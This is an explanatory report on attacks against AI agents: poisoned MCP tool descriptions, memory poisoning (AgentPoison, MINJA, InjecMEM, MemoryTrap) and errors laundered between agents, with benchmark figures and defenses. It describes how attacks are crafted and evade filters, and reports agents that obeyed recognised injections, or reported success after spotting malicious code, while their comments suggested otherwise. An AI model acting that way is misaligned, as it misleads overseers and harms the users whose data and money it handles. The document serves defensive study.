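This was an authentication flaw, since the extension failed to establish who was making the request. The attack didn't use planted text to deceive the model, and the flaw was the same whichever Claude model the user had selected. Manifold's suggested fix, rejecting clicks that come from scripts, is also conventional. But once the forged request got through, Claude would carry it out with the user's access to the mailbox, just as a deceived agent would. A company that sorts its incidents into failed identity checks and misplaced trust will therefore have trouble classifying this one.

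The Amazon Q compromise was a different mix, combining a familiar kind of error with a planted prompt meant to mislead an agent. AWS traced the intruder's access to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. Agents also have ordinary software bugs, and one that AWS announced in June 2026 involved no deceived model. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), the software behind Amazon Q's plugins could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration files once the user had opened the project and agreed to trust it.

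### How often misleading descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark of misleading tool descriptions, with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers. Each case adds a poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones. An attack succeeds if the model uses a legitimate tool to do the harm, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. The attack success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model configurations and was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%.

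The models almost never refused, and even the most cautious one did so in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text, which is as much luck as safety. In another 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark doesn't count this as a success for the attacker, but a company would still not want it to happen.

Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted succeeded most often, at an average rate of 46.7%. Attacks that made the model perform an unrelated action averaged 36.7% or 26.7%, depending on what triggered them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the call still matches the user's request. For example, if the manager asks for a payment, the assistant makes one with only the account number changed.

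Wang and colleagues also took planted instructions from an older benchmark, where they had appeared in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. This seems to contradict Invariant Labs, which found descriptions the easier route. Text written for one place probably doesn't suit the other, because a result is the latest thing the model has read, while a description is one of many that stay in the context throughout. A good score against instructions planted in emails is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a poisoned tool.

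Shaikh and Montaruli published newer results in November 2026. They tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios in 12 software setups (eleven frameworks and one direct connection to the model). Wang and colleagues had recorded only the tool calls that models issued, but Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run and set up a server to receive any stolen data. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but it varied widely between models, as this selection shows.

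| Model | Successful attacks | Valid runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

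The 2025 benchmark found that more capable models were often easier to mislead, supposedly because they followed instructions better. For example, turning on extended reasoning raised the rate for the small model Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The later results don't follow this pattern. Newer Claude models did far better than older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the developers' work on alignment is the most plausible reason, though their test couldn't isolate its effect.

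Rates from the two benchmarks aren't comparable because the attacks, the surrounding software and the definition of success all differed. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in the first and 3.6% in the second, so a company should be wary of any single figure for "vulnerability to tool poisoning".

In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but carried out the instruction anyway. A monitor that read only the model's comments would have wrongly indicated that the model had resisted these attacks.

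Of the 2,113 attacks counted as successful, only 255, or about 2.8% of all valid runs, delivered the planted secret to the researchers' server. Another 487 contacted that server without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a harmful call but no data reached the researchers' server, usually because the call went to a dummy tool on the malicious server that only recorded the request. A real attacker's tool would have received whatever the call contained, so 2.8% is best read as a lower limit.

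Changed arguments again had the highest success rate of any attack class, at 51.9%. That figure probably comes from one scenario, because it covers 208 runs and a single scenario could produce at most $12 \times 18 = 216$. The earlier benchmark had hundreds of such cases, so the agreement between the two benchmarks is stronger evidence than the newer figure alone.

The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 setups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none deliberately checked tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five disclosures to four vendors, who rejected all of them. The security policy of Haystack, one of the frameworks, makes applications responsible for validating outside input. One argument for this is that an application's developer knows best which tools it needs, but the developer may well assume that the framework has already checked them.

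### Fixing and reviewing descriptions

The most direct defense against the WhatsApp attack is to tie the user's approval to the exact text of the tool's description. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The client recomputes the hash whenever the server sends its list of tools, and asks the user to approve the tool again if the hash has changed. Shaikh and Montaruli propose this kind of hashing. None of the frameworks they examined compared a new description with the previous one.

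Hashing would have exposed the switch in the Invariant Labs demonstration, but it doesn't catch a description that was harmful from the start. A server can also change what a tool does without changing its description, as *MCP-38* points out, in which case the hash still matches. Honest suppliers update their tools too, which would add to the approval requests that users already tune out.

Somebody therefore has to judge the text itself. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It blocked 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, since only 26 scenarios placed the attack text mainly in the tool's description. The false alarms are less of a problem than they would be for email. An accounts department receives messages all day but connects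 a new tool perhaps a few times a year, so a person has time to read the flagged descriptions properly.

Shaikh and Montaruli cite a more elaborate detector, MindGuard, which examines the model's internal attention to see whether a tool's description is distorting its plans. Between 94% and 99% of its alarms were correct. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

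A reviewer also needs to see the same text as the model. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains how a tool description can look harmless in the approval window but deliver additional text to the model. Models may not always act on text disguised this way. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test of unusual character encoding, none of 209 runs succeeded. Still, there is little reason for an approval window to hide anything the model receives, and a client could refuse a description that contains invisible characters.

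Another approach is to ignore the supplier's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) mentions one such proposal, TRUSTDESC. The approach makes sense when the company can inspect the code, but many MCP tools run on someone else's server. It also doesn't show whether the tool is safe, because a harmful tool can have an accurate description.

### Approved lists and their limits

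An approved list restricts an agent to particular tools, commands or tasks. Claude for Chrome, for example, limited other extensions to nine fixed tasks, which reduced the danger because they could no longer write their own instructions for Claude. But as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out, the list didn't limit which extensions could request those tasks. Reading the user's mail was on the list because users want Claude to do that.

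Lists also tend to include actions that seem too minor to need approval. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) that its coding tools could run some simple search and display commands without human confirmation. That exception made an attack possible when the agent had access to a malicious file. Whether a command is harmless depends on what the agent passes to it, so a list of command names isn't enough to determine which actions are safe.

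The clearest measured effect of a simple rule comes from Pydantic AI, a framework that rejects a tool if its name matches one it already has. Its overall attack success rate was 16.6%, well below most of the others. In 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name, so the framework stopped 250 runs before the model saw anything. Without those runs, the rate is

$$\frac{123}{742-250} = 25.0\%$$

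which is about the same as for the other frameworks. The rule blocked one kind of attack completely and did nothing for the rest. Its developers seem to have intended it to prevent confusion between tools, and it costs little, so other frameworks would do well to copy it.

### Checks on arguments and calls

Attacks that changed arguments were the most successful in both benchmarks, so checking arguments should help more than checking tool names. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each intended call with the user's original request before it runs. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* lists several broadly similar systems, including VIGIL, which verifies actions before they take effect, and MCPFixGen, which reverses steps that look abnormal. Reversal works better for file edits than for payments that have already been sent.

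Shaikh and Montaruli's results for the framework AG2 suggest that limits on tool execution can stop many attacks. AG2 had the lowest attack success rate of the frameworks tested, at 4.6%, and nothing reached the researchers' server in any run. Deceived models still produced harmful calls, but AG2 rarely completed them because of how it runs tools. This protection was a side effect of its design, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice. A low attack success rate also has to be weighed against how much legitimate work the framework still completes, since one that blocked every outgoing call would have an even lower rate but be useless to an accounts department.

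A useful check on payments needs a source of truth that the incoming email can't influence. The payment tool could compare the account number in each call with the one in the company's supplier records, and stop the payment if they differ. That would catch the invoice with the false account number even if the assistant had accepted the invoice as genuine. But if the assistant can also update the supplier records, it may copy the false number there first, and the payment would then pass the check.

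## Poisoned memory

Supplier records that an agent can edit are part of its memory, and a false account number there can outlast the email that supplied it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help desk agent that reads a log entry in which an outsider claims that a user named Bob is an administrator. The agent records in its memory that Bob has administrator rights, and in a later session it trusts his requests more because of that record. Nothing in the later session comes from the outsider, so a filter that checks new messages for planted text would not catch the attack.

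### Where agents keep what they remember

"Memory" covers several kinds of storage, which differ in who can write to them and how their contents get back into the context.

| Kind of memory | Who usually writes it | How it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Saved preferences | The assistant, after a user states a wish | The harness adds them to later conversations |
| Notes on past work | The agent, after a task | A search finds notes related to the new task |
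| Document store | Employees, other software and sometimes outsiders | A search finds related passages |
| Configuration files | The user, the agent or an installed program | The harness loads them when a session starts |
| Summary of a long conversation | A model | It replaces the earlier messages |

A poisoned note in a searchable store takes effect only when a later question resembles it, while a poisoned line in a configuration file can affect every session. However, the attacker usually needs more access to edit that file.

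### How an entry loses its origin

Suppose a stranger posing as the company's paper supplier emails the accounts department to say that the supplier's bank details have changed. The office assistant reads the email during another task and makes no payment. At the end of the session, its memory system condenses what happened into a few notes. One of them records as fact that the paper supplier has a new account, although this was only a claim by the email's sender.

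The system then stores the note next to notes from the accounts manager. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that three common agent frameworks don't label stored documents with their source by default. A month later, the manager asks the assistant to pay the supplier. The assistant searches its memory, finds the note and sends the new account number to the payment agent.

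The harness could have saved the sender's address with the note, but many systems discard it at the first step. Without it, neither the assistant nor a person reading its notes can tell whether information came from the stranger or the manager.

### Why a search doesn't rank by trust

Most large memories use similarity search. An embedding model turns each stored text into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the new question, $q$, and the system scores each stored text, $m$, by the angle between the two lists:

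$$\text{similarity}(q,m)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(m)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(m)\rVert}$$

Here $E$ is the embedding. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and lower when their directions differ. The system puts the highest-scoring texts into the context.

If the manager asks which account to use for the paper supplier, the scores might look like this (the numbers are made up):

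| Stored note | Where the fact came from | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The account to use for the paper supplier is now the one ending in 4471 | A stranger's email | 0.91 |
| Confirmed by phone: paper supplier, account ending in 2086 | The accounts manager | 0.78 |
| The paper supplier delivers on Tuesdays | A delivery slip | 0.42 |

The stranger's note comes first because its wording is closest to the question. The formula doesn't use the middle column, which is there for the reader. If the system returns two notes, the model may detect the conflict, though it may still treat the "new" account as a replacement for the old one. If the system returns only one, the model never receives the manager's note.

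Similarity search also favors attackers because they can word their text to match the questions they expect. A system that recorded where each note came from could correct for this, for example by halving the score of anything from an outsider. The stranger's note would then score about 0.46 and fall below the manager's. But this wouldn't help with a new supplier, since there would be no trusted note to rank above the false one.

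### What the early attacks assumed

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known attack on agent memory, assumed an attacker with a lot of access. The attacker could add entries to the memory and knew how the embedding model worked, although the attack also carried over to other embedding models. It was tested on agents for driving, answering questions and working with health records, and took effect only when a user's question contained a particular trigger phrase. The abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but according to the body of the paper, 82% is the rate at which the search found the poisoned entries, and the attack succeeded from start to finish 63% of the time.

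Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker can poison an agent's memory without writing to it directly. The attacker, an ordinary user, asked questions that led the agent to generate and save false reasoning. In one health-records test, the attacker tried to make the agent look up the wrong patient whenever someone asked about a chosen victim. The agent saved the false reasoning in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of later questions about the victims produced the result the attacker wanted.

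This attack, known as MINJA, works only when different users share one memory. In the tests, the memories started nearly empty, with four records or none. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the success rate on one set of health records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second set and in a shopping test, the rate barely changed, so a fuller memory does not reliably protect against the attack.

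Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) includes a worked example of how an attacker could corrupt an agent's memory and use it to steal data. Microsoft's red team targeted an email assistant, which forwarded confidential internal messages. The attack worked in 40% of the first tests and in more than 80% after the team changed the assistant's own prompt. The success of such an attack can therefore depend as much on a company's instructions to its assistant as on the attacker's email.

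### One message to a memory the attacker can't see

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a single interaction with the agent and no access to its memory. One part of the planted text made the whole text likely to come up in searches on a chosen topic, such as health. The other part made the model give a fixed reply, in this case a rude refusal to answer.

On MemoryOS, the main memory system in the tests, the search found the planted text for 46.5% of questions on the topic. When it did, the model gave the attacker's reply 76.6% of the time. The overall success rate is the product of the two:

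$$0.465 \times 0.766 \approx 0.356$$

The chance that a user would be affected was therefore about 36%, not 76.6%. The search also found the planted text less often as the memory grew, succeeding for 61.4% of first questions on the topic but only 35.4% over the first fifty. On a second memory system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%.

The attacker needed full access to the weights of the model behind the agent, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Text prepared for that model worked nearly as well on a fine-tuned copy, but never on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions from the same family. When Tian and colleagues prepared the text on two sizes together, it worked on the 14-billion version in 64.2% of the cases where the search found it. This is a serious concern for companies that build on popular open models. The results provide little evidence about closed models, or about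 memory systems that rewrite a conversation before storing it, because the attack depends on the exact wording.

### A planted company policy

Ahad and colleagues tested an attack that requires only permission to upload a document to a store that several agents share and enough knowledge of the field to write plausible policy. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the agents use. The researchers wrote 70 false policies for financial and health-record systems, each designed to make agents include an identifier, such as a customer number, in reports that should have left it out. They placed each policy among 90 genuine documents and had three agents produce a report.

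Two of the four safety classifiers flagged some of the material they checked, although the paper's abstract states that none of the four made any detections at 510 checkpoints. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the policies at upload. AprielGuard, which its developers trained to recognize memory poisoning, made no detections at 508 checkpoints, and Granite Guardian also made none. A company that used all four and acted on any alarm would have caught some of the attacks.

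The team argues that the documents' official style fools the classifiers. To test this, it rewrote five of the documents as blunt commands. WildGuard caught four of the five, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian caught only one each, so style can't be the whole explanation.

The abstract's other main figure, 59 of 65, counts planted documents, not agents. For 59 of the 65 documents that had a measurable effect, the main model cited the false policy as its authority in its written reasoning and then complied. The figure therefore describes how successful attacks worked, not how often attacks succeed. It also suggests monitoring agents' reasoning as a defense. The classifiers checked the documents and the finished reports but not the reasoning, where monitoring could have revealed which document an agent was following.

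The size of the harm is hard to estimate because most of the measured harm depends on one model's judgment. A literal search found a forbidden identifier in 19.5% of the outputs, but a model acting as judge found one in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues may be right that the results differ because many outputs conveyed the identifier without naming the field.

### From storage to action in five memory systems

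Chu had found no agent-security benchmark that followed an attack beyond one session, but Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) now provide one in *MemoryDojo*. They built 155 sequences of everyday tasks, such as handling email and banking, and gave the agent a fresh context for each task, so that only its memory carried over. They planted one instruction in a tool result, normally in the first session, and did not intervene again. The attacker in this test has no access to the agent's memory, the model or the user's requests.

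The table gives their results for 93 sequences, each limited to one kind of work. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column shows results for planted text that a second model had improved by trial and error for each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored the text | Found it in later sessions | Agent obeyed in later tasks | Agent obeyed improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
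| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the instruction almost every time, so the systems differ mostly in what happens after storage. In one run that the team inspected, for example, Graphiti kept the planted text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which left out the instruction. Even when a search did find the text, the agent obeyed the instruction only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0.

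Yang and colleagues also filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, in sequences that mixed different kinds of work. This is closer to what an assistant's memory would hold after months of work for a company. Agents then obeyed in none of the later tasks with Letta and in 5.3% with Memora, the highest rate of any system. Because each sequence contained many tasks, the agent with Memora still obeyed at least once in 45% of the sequences.

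Poisoned entries can also multiply. An agent that acts on a false note may save a record of what it did, and that record also contains the instruction. With the improved text in A-MEM, 63% of the searches that returned any poisoned entries returned at least one of these later records.

### Summaries as filter and disguise

Summarizing a session can remove an attack by accident. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from each session, which probably explains why it failed to store the planted text in 39% of cases. With the improved text, the failure rate fell to 23%.

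A summary can disguise a poisoned entry, because it can present an outsider's claim as the assistant's own words. Once the harness has dropped the original email from the context, the model can no longer check who made the claim. Ahad and colleagues describe the same weakness in their defense, which labels outside documents. When an agent summarizes a labeled document, the summary loses the label and counts as the company's own work.

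Passing the label on to every summary that draws on outside text would fix this. But an office assistant reads outside email all day, so nearly all its summaries would soon carry the label, and it would no longer help tell them apart. A system could instead label each sentence, but then a model has to decide which source each sentence came from, and it may get this wrong. Ahad and colleagues leave summaries that preserve origins to future work.

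### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory concerns advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft reported on links behind website buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different such prompts in links from email traffic. They came from 31 legitimate businesses, including a security vendor and companies in health and finance.

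Such a prompt reaches the model as the user's own message because the user clicked the button. Training a model to trust webpages less than users therefore offers little protection.

Microsoft observed attempts but didn't measure how many memories changed or how many recommendations resulted. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some earlier reports in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. Still, the companies evidently thought the method worth trying, and free tools can generate these links.

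### MemoryTrap

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes in memory files on the user's computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, the part of the context with the most authority. Cisco's researchers prepared a software project that included a harmful package. Claude offered to install the project's packages, and when the user approved, the harmful package's installation code overwrote the memory files and changed the agent's settings. The planted instructions then applied in every project, even after a restart.

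The researchers first used a harmless instruction, which was to start every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude followed it each time. They then planted false security advice. When they asked where to store a secret access key, the agent recommended putting it in the source code, where others could read it, and gave no warning.

This was a demonstration, and Cisco reported no victims in its disclosure. An attacker who can run code on a developer's computer can also do a lot of harm without touching the agent's memory. Anthropic took a similar position. It treats the user of the machine, and any program running as that user, as fully trusted, and it holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. It still changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer go into the system prompt. The change gives those memories less authority but doesn't stop a malicious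 package from editing the memory files.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a co-lead of its entry on memory poisoning, emphasizes that the attack began with a routine step in a developer's work. This is a fair concern, since few developers read every package they install. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the Cisco researchers, describes a single poisoned memory entry spreading between users and sub-agents. Cisco's disclosure demonstrates the spread across one user's projects and sessions, but mentions colleagues only as people the bad advice could reach.

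### Why the delay hampers an investigation

The session in which an agent misbehaves may look routine, as in Chu's refund case. The email that planted a poisoned note may be weeks old, and someone may have deleted it. Microsoft's suggested searches for the advertising links cover at most 30 days of raw data, so they would miss the receipt in Chu's case, which arrived six weeks before the fraud.

An agent may not change its memory until after the session in which it reads the planted text. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an assistant processes a document with hidden instructions and does nothing. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant writes the attacker's content to its memory. The user's schedule eventually leaks, and an investigator would need to connect the leak to both the document and the later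 conversation. Users are also less likely to notice such changes because assistants often update their memory in the background.

An investigator who can't find the poisoned memory may blame the model. Ahad and colleagues tested three automated methods for finding the source of an agent's error on 64 failures caused by poisoned memory. One method attributed all 64 to the model, the result given in the abstract. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. A company that blamed the model and retrained it would leave the false document in place, and the failure would recur.

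Ahad and colleagues also claim that field data show 31 organizations caught in this cycle of retraining, but in their source, Microsoft's report, the 31 companies were planting the prompts.

They also prove that an audit of the model alone can't distinguish poisoned memory from a faulty model, since both can produce identical logs. The proof holds for an investigator who never looks at the memory, but one who has the stored entries can remove them and rerun the task, much as Gong and colleagues did with suspicious text in a single session.

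### Defenses and what they cost

Several of the studies tested defenses, though each did so against its own attacks, so the rows below aren't comparable with one another.

| Defense | Tested by | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model screens questions for any risk, two health datasets | Dong and colleagues | Flagged 123 and 121 of 135 malicious questions | Flagged 34 and 3 of 50 harmless ones |
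| The same screening, shopping and general questions | Dong and colleagues | Flagged 53 of 135 and 29 of 90 | Flagged 0 and 2 of 50 |
| Prompt Guard, a filter for planted instructions | Tian and colleagues | Cut attack success from 35.6% to 26.7% | Blocked no harmless entries |
| A filter for unusual wording | Tian and colleagues | Stopped every attack | Blocked 71.8% of harmless entries |
| A-MemGuard, which looks for agreement among memories | Ahad and colleagues | Missed half of the false policies | Blocked 8 of 10 genuine documents |
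| Lasting origin labels, with instructions removed from outside text | Ahad and colleagues | Blocked 107 of 110 attacks | Loss of useful content not measured |
| Rerunning the task without suspect entries | Ahad and colleagues | Found the cause in 21 of 24 usable cases | No false alarms in 14 harmless cases, but many reruns |

**Checks on writing** are the obvious place to start, because an entry that never reaches the memory doesn't have to be removed later. Microsoft filters content before Microsoft 365 Copilot saves it, and also checks whether an explicit request to save a memory matches what the user wanted. It gives no success rates for either. In the independent tests, filters either missed most attacks or blocked too much, except on the second health dataset, where the screening prompt worked well. The same prompt flagged most of the harmless questions in the first dataset, so a company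 would have to test a filter on its own data before relying on it.

A stricter rule in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy requires outside validation of every memory update. An accounts manager who had to approve every note, including those about delivery days, would soon tire of it. Requiring approval only for bank details, permissions and standing instructions would keep the number of requests manageable, though someone would have to decide which notes belong in those groups.

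**Recording where text came from** has the best measured result. An earlier system, FIDES, labeled text from outside but kept the labels only for the current session. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, FIDES lost the label in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Their version stores the label with the document. When an agent later retrieves an outside document, the system removes any instructions about which fields to include in a report.

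The defense's results varied by subject. It stopped all 24 attacks in the financial tests but failed on health records with two of the models, which picked up the forbidden identifiers from earlier reports that the agents had saved. It removes instructions by matching patterns in the text, so an attacker could evade the defense by rewording them. It would probably not stop the paper supplier's false account number, since there is no instruction to remove. The label would still be useful there if the payment tool refused account numbers that came from outside.

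**Separation between users** blocks MINJA in its basic form, because one user's false reasoning never enters another user's memory. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over the victim's account, but that is much harder, and ordinary login security helps prevent it. Separation also keeps agents from learning from work they did for other people. It doesn't stop an attack emailed to the victim, because the victim's own assistant reads the email and saves the note.

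**Comparing memories** can reveal an entry that contradicts the others, but a true entry will also contradict older ones if something has really changed, such as the paper supplier's bank. Ahad and colleagues instead flagged any document that came up in the searches of all three agents, even though the agents asked about different things. This separated the false policies from the genuine documents perfectly. However, an attacker could evade the check by planting several narrow documents, one for each agent, and a larger company would presumably have some genuine policies that apply to everyone, which the check could wrongly flag.

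**Clean-up** starts with finding the poisoned entry. Rerunning the task with one stored entry removed at a time worked well in the tests, but it takes several runs per entry, which adds up to many runs in a large memory. It can also fail when several entries can each cause the harm on their own, as copies of a poisoned note might, because removing one leaves the others in place. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in the company's audit logs, so an investigator at least has a list of changes to work from.

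Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they don't recognize, and consider a full reset if they have clicked suspicious links. A reset removes the copies too, but it also erases everything useful the assistant has learned. It may also make the next attack easier, since planted text generally had more effect in Yang and colleagues' tests when the memory was empty. Restoring a backup from before the first suspicious entry would avoid both problems, if someone can work out when that entry was made.

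## Trust between agents

The false account number in the office assistant's notes costs the company nothing until the payment agent acts on it. The payment agent can't see the stranger's email or the note, and it pays because its payment requests normally come from the assistant.

Any agent that works with others has to rely on their messages. There is less evidence about multi-agent systems than about single agents. Most of the attack experiments that Baek and colleagues reviewed involved single agents.

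### What a receiver knows about a message

Agents exchange information in three main ways.

| Channel | What the receiver knows about the origin | What it usually assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Which agent sent it, but not where that agent got the content | The sender has a good reason to ask and has its facts right |
| Shared workspace or memory | Often only that an entry exists, and perhaps who saved it last | Someone on the team put it there for a purpose |
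| Results that an orchestrator collects | Which sub-agent had the task, but not what that sub-agent read | The result is an honest answer to the question |

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies message each other directly, much as MCP connects agents to tools. Each agent publishes a card describing its abilities. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* points out that the agent assigning a task uses these cards to choose which agent gets it, so an agent that exaggerates its abilities may win tasks it shouldn't get.

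Trust also depends on rank. Chu notes that sub-agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents in a lower-status role were more likely to comply with another agent's unsafe request. Some of the requests were as mild as telling a dirty joke, so the result may not extend to actions such as making payments. Still, it suggests that telling an agent it is a subordinate could make it less critical of the requests it receives.

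An orchestrator in turn depends on its sub-agents' reports. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content that agents produce from information about the work, such as error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator uses these messages and updates to decide which agent to call next, so an outsider who can influence them can redirect the whole system.

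### How a stranger's claim becomes a colleague's report

Suppose the accounts department adds a mail agent that reads incoming email and passes on whatever matters. It summarizes the stranger's email about the paper supplier's bank account in one line, which, like the note in the assistant's memory, omits the sender's address and the odd wording. The assistant receives this line from the mail agent and sends the account number to the payment agent. Both messages really do come from the agents named as their senders, although the number originally came from the stranger.

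Triedman and colleagues call this laundering, and describe the sub-agents as confused deputies. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured part of what gets lost. They stored records of 180 fictional facts in files and added forged records. A careful reader could find two flaws in each forgery: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

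In one test with five forged documents, when Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the forgery's missing origin in all 180 runs and accepted the false claim in one. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported to Opus 5, it mentioned the missing origin in only 96 of 180 runs, and Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 75.

A missing warning explains only part of this. Opus 5 gave the false answer after 54 of the 84 reports without a warning, but also after 21 of the 96 that had one. With another kind of forgery, Haiku 4.5 dropped the warning even more often, but this made no clear difference to the errors.

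Whether an agent trusts a message also depends on how the harness presents it. Wang and Mannby delivered the same false report in two forms. Agents accepted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's task, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Agents seem to trust results they requested more than unsolicited messages from peers.

Agents can also fail to report threats they detect. In several of Triedman and colleagues' runs, a coding agent recognized a program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the agent to run the program.

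### How far one error can travel

Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, $(A, C)$, where $A$ is the set of agents and $C$ the set of connections between them. Here a connection $(m, j)$ means that agent $j$ reads what agent $m$ writes. If no agent checks its inputs, the agents that an error in agent $i$ can reach are easy to find. Start with $i$ alone and keep adding every agent that reads from one already in the set:

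$$R_0 = \{i\}, \qquad R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\, j : (m,j) \in C \text{ for some } m \in R_k \,\}$$

The set stops growing once it contains every agent at risk. In the accounts department, suppose that a records agent sends the assistant a daily list of supplier details, and that a reporting agent summarizes the week's payments for the manager:

```
mail agent -----+
                +--> assistant --+--> payment agent --+
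records agent --+                |                    +--> reporting agent
                                 +--------------------+
```

Now suppose that someone makes a small improvement and lets the reporting agent save its summaries where the records agent will read them.

| Where the error starts | Other agents it can reach | With the extra connection |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Assistant, payment, reporting | All four |
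| Records agent | Assistant, payment, reporting | Assistant, payment, reporting |
| Assistant | Payment, reporting | Payment, reporting, records |
| Payment agent | Reporting | Reporting, records, assistant |
| Reporting agent | None | Records, assistant, payment |

The extra connection creates a loop. A mistake in a weekly summary used to mislead only the manager, but now it can influence the next payment. The false account number can also return to the assistant after someone corrected it there. In many systems an orchestrator sends out tasks and collects the results, so every connection runs both ways, and an error can spread from any agent to any other within two steps.

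The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated such a loop in July 2025 in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*. One agent could create webpages, and another could visit them and pass tasks back to the first. A single malicious page led the two agents to call each other until one had saved a lasting harmful preference. The company advises developers to avoid loops where they can.

An attacker doesn't need access to the connections between agents, because a compromised agent spreads the malicious material in its ordinary messages. Chu cites a simulation in which one manipulated image, passed from agent to agent, compromised more than a million of them, though few companies have that many agents exchanging images.

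The graph shows the worst case, not the likely one. Wang and Mannby estimated how often an error survives one step. In their chain, an attacker argued with a worker agent, which then wrote a report for an aggregator, an agent that combines others' reports. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original record. When the worker had been fooled, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. At that rate, a false claim would survive three steps about 98% of the time:

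$$\left(\frac{751}{757}\right)^3 \approx 0.976$$

However, the aggregators had nothing to check the report against, and a careful person in their position would have made the same mistake. When Wang and Mannby also gave them the original record, none of the aggregators' 780 answers was wrong.

Errors don't always spread so easily. In a small trial reported in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), planted prompts mostly failed to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret. One agent did reveal it, but the other two didn't repeat it.

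### What the 82% figure counted

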